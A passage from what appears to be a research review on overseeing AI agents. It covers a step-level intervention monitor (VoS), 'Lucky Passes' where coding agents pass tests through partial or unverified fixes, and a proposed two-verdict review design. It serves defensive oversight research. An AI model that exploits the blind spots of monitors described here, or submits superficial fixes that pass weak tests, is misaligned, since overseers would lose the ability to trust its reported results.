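In a small follow-up, a judge checked every output of a customer-support agent during the run. It could trigger one retry, with its criticism added to the agent's context. Giving the judge 20 examples of good criticism produced a small but statistically significant improvement over giving it none. Poor or mixed examples made no significant difference. Because the baseline was a judge without examples, the result is better evidence for the value of the examples than for the value of the check.

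### What an intervention achieves at each step

Most tests of interventions cover only the steps where an alarm went off, so they can't tell whether another moment would have been better. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, instead tried an intervention at every step except the last. They took 1,864 runs by two agents, based on the models Gemma and Qwen, in three simulated environments. After each step, they inserted one of four kinds of message and let the agent continue to the end:

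- the agent's own reflection on its progress
- a critique by a copy of the agent that had checked the work so far
- the next action, chosen by a stronger model
- advice based on a list of the agent's past mistakes

This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, every kind of message lowered the success rate on average when it arrived at a random point in a run that would have succeeded without it. The worst kind lowered it by 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

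Li and colleagues used these results to train a monitor, VoS, that predicts how much a message would help at each step. Its only inputs are the step number and 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, such as the probability the agent's model assigned to the words it generated, so it doesn't read the steps themselves. VoS intervenes when the predicted gain passes a threshold. This threshold is based on a "harm budget", the share of successful runs that VoS may disturb. The researchers chose budgets between 5% and 30% using the training runs. Raising the budget to 100% reduced the gain in 9 of 12 settings.

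Two versions of VoS were tested. One decided after each step, using only the run up to that point. The other used the uncertainty scores for the whole run, but not its result, and could return the agent to an earlier step. The table shows each environment's own score as a percentage.

| Environment and agent | No intervention | Prefix only | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
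| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks), Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop (online shopping), Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

Both versions helped in every setting, with an average gain of 6.9 points from the prefix and 8.7 from the whole run. Two thirds of that difference comes from Qwen on ALFWorld, and the later steps may not explain all of it because the two versions also used different statistical models. Waiting for the whole run therefore added little accuracy in most settings, and it worked only because a simulator can return to an earlier step, which an agent can't do after sending a real payment.

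Part of the gain came from simply running the agent again. For Gemma on ALFWorld, the whole-run version's gain fell from 10.7 points to 5.0 after the researchers subtracted the effect of returning to the same step and continuing without a message.

The researchers retrained VoS on AppWorld with Gemma, replacing the measured effects with hindsight labels of whether each step was correct. The score fell from 73.4 to 71.6 for the whole-run version and from 73.6 to 72.6 for the prefix version, though the second drop is small compared with the variation between tests. They also found that a message helped less after a step judged incorrect than after one judged correct. In runs that could be saved, the first judged error usually came in the last third, while help was most valuable around the middle. A judge that accurately locates an error may therefore intervene too late to be of most use.

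VoS acts after a step has taken effect, so it can limit the consequences of a bad action but can't block the action. It also learns only from changes in the task score, which may not distinguish a run that fails harmlessly from one that deletes a customer's data.

### Successful runs with a poor process

Early checks also matter for runs that end well, because a good result can hide bad work from later review. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among coding agents, whose work usually counts as a success if the final code passes a set of tests. They analysed 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks, and 1,136 of those runs passed.

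For each task, they merged five passing runs, excluding the run being scored, into a map of known ways to reach a solution. A program labelled every action as exploring, editing, verifying or organising. It then scored each run from 0 to 100, mainly by how much of the map the run covered and whether its activities came in a sensible order. They called passing runs that scored below 47 "Lucky Passes".

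There were 122 of these, or 10.7% of the passing runs. In 42, the agent kept trying until something worked. In 41, it made a partial fix that the tests failed to catch, and in 19 it made a quick fix without checking it. In another 5, it explored far more than it needed to. In the last 15, it took a valid but unusual route, and excluding these lowers the share to 9.4%. The rate varied from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

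Process scores only partly agreed with results. A passing run scored higher than a failing one about 77% of the time, even though the researchers chose the score's weights to separate passes from failures on other runs. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between pass rate and the average process score of passing runs was only about 0.24. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, passed 77.3% of the time, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky.

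The 10.7% figure depends on how Sahoo and colleagues defined a good process. They had people check the labels for individual actions, but not whether the low-scoring runs were lucky. They took the cut-off of 47 from one formula and applied it to scores from another. Some signs of disorder were also more common in the best runs than in the lucky ones. Loops where the agent went back over earlier work appeared in 47.6% of top-scoring passes but only 18.0% of Lucky Passes, probably because the top-scoring runs were longer. Since the map comes from passing runs, the score also partly measures resemblance to earlier successes, some of which were lucky themselves.

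A developer who reviews only failures would open the 679 failed runs and none of the 122 Lucky Passes. Reviewing a random tenth of the passing runs would add about 114 runs and find about 12 Lucky Passes. In 57 of the 122, the agent never verified its work, and a simple check before it submitted the code could have caught that without a full review. The scoring method can't run that early because it needs the finished run.

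### Keeping two verdicts on the same step

The two views can work together if each has its own job and its own record. One arrangement would have three stages:

1. Before a risky action, a judge that sees the prefix and the proposed action approves it, blocks it or passes it to a person.
2. The system stores the verdict, the reason and exactly what the judge saw, in a log that later reviewers can add to but not change.
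3. After the run, a reviewer reads all of it, including the result, and records a second verdict. The review covers all failures, all blocked actions and a random sample of successes.

Suppose an agent refunds a customer because the order record lists the parcel as lost, and a later message shows that it had arrived that morning. The first verdict, made before the message arrived, was sound in approving the refund, even though the second verdict, made after it, is that the refund was a mistake. The remedy is to have the agent refresh the record before paying. If the agent had never opened the record, the first judge could have seen that in the prefix and should have blocked the refund. If the second verdict overwrote the first, both cases would be recorded as errors by the first judge, and retraining it on those records would teach it to block sound refunds.

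The stored verdict also protects against the form of hindsight bias in which people misremember their own forecasts. When the first judge is a person, nobody has to rely on that person's memory of what they thought before the result was known. A reviewer who needs a fresh opinion on soundness can get one from a judge that hasn't seen the outcome.

Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement separately. Experiments with *Counsel* and those by Vasudev and colleagues tested checks during a run, but in simulated tasks and mostly with automatic retries or warnings. None of them tested asking a person to approve an action, which may disrupt good runs less because it needn't add anything to the agent's context.

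OSWorld-Pro offers a partial precedent for recording verdicts separately. Each reviewer had to submit their own labels before seeing the annotator's, which kept the annotator's labels from swaying them. The software then highlighted the differences. The two sets of labels agreed closely, with kappas from 0.85 to 0.99. However, both people had seen the whole run, so the procedure didn't test whether a verdict based on the prefix alone improves a later review.

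A language model doing the final review can also be poor at recognising when a subgoal was impossible, which a reviewer needs to do to tell whether an agent should have stopped sooner. The best judge that Wang and colleagues tested read each run in full and scored an F1 of 61.9 on this, against 91.6 for people. It was almost as reliable as people at deciding whether subgoals had been completed, at 94.1% against 95.6%.
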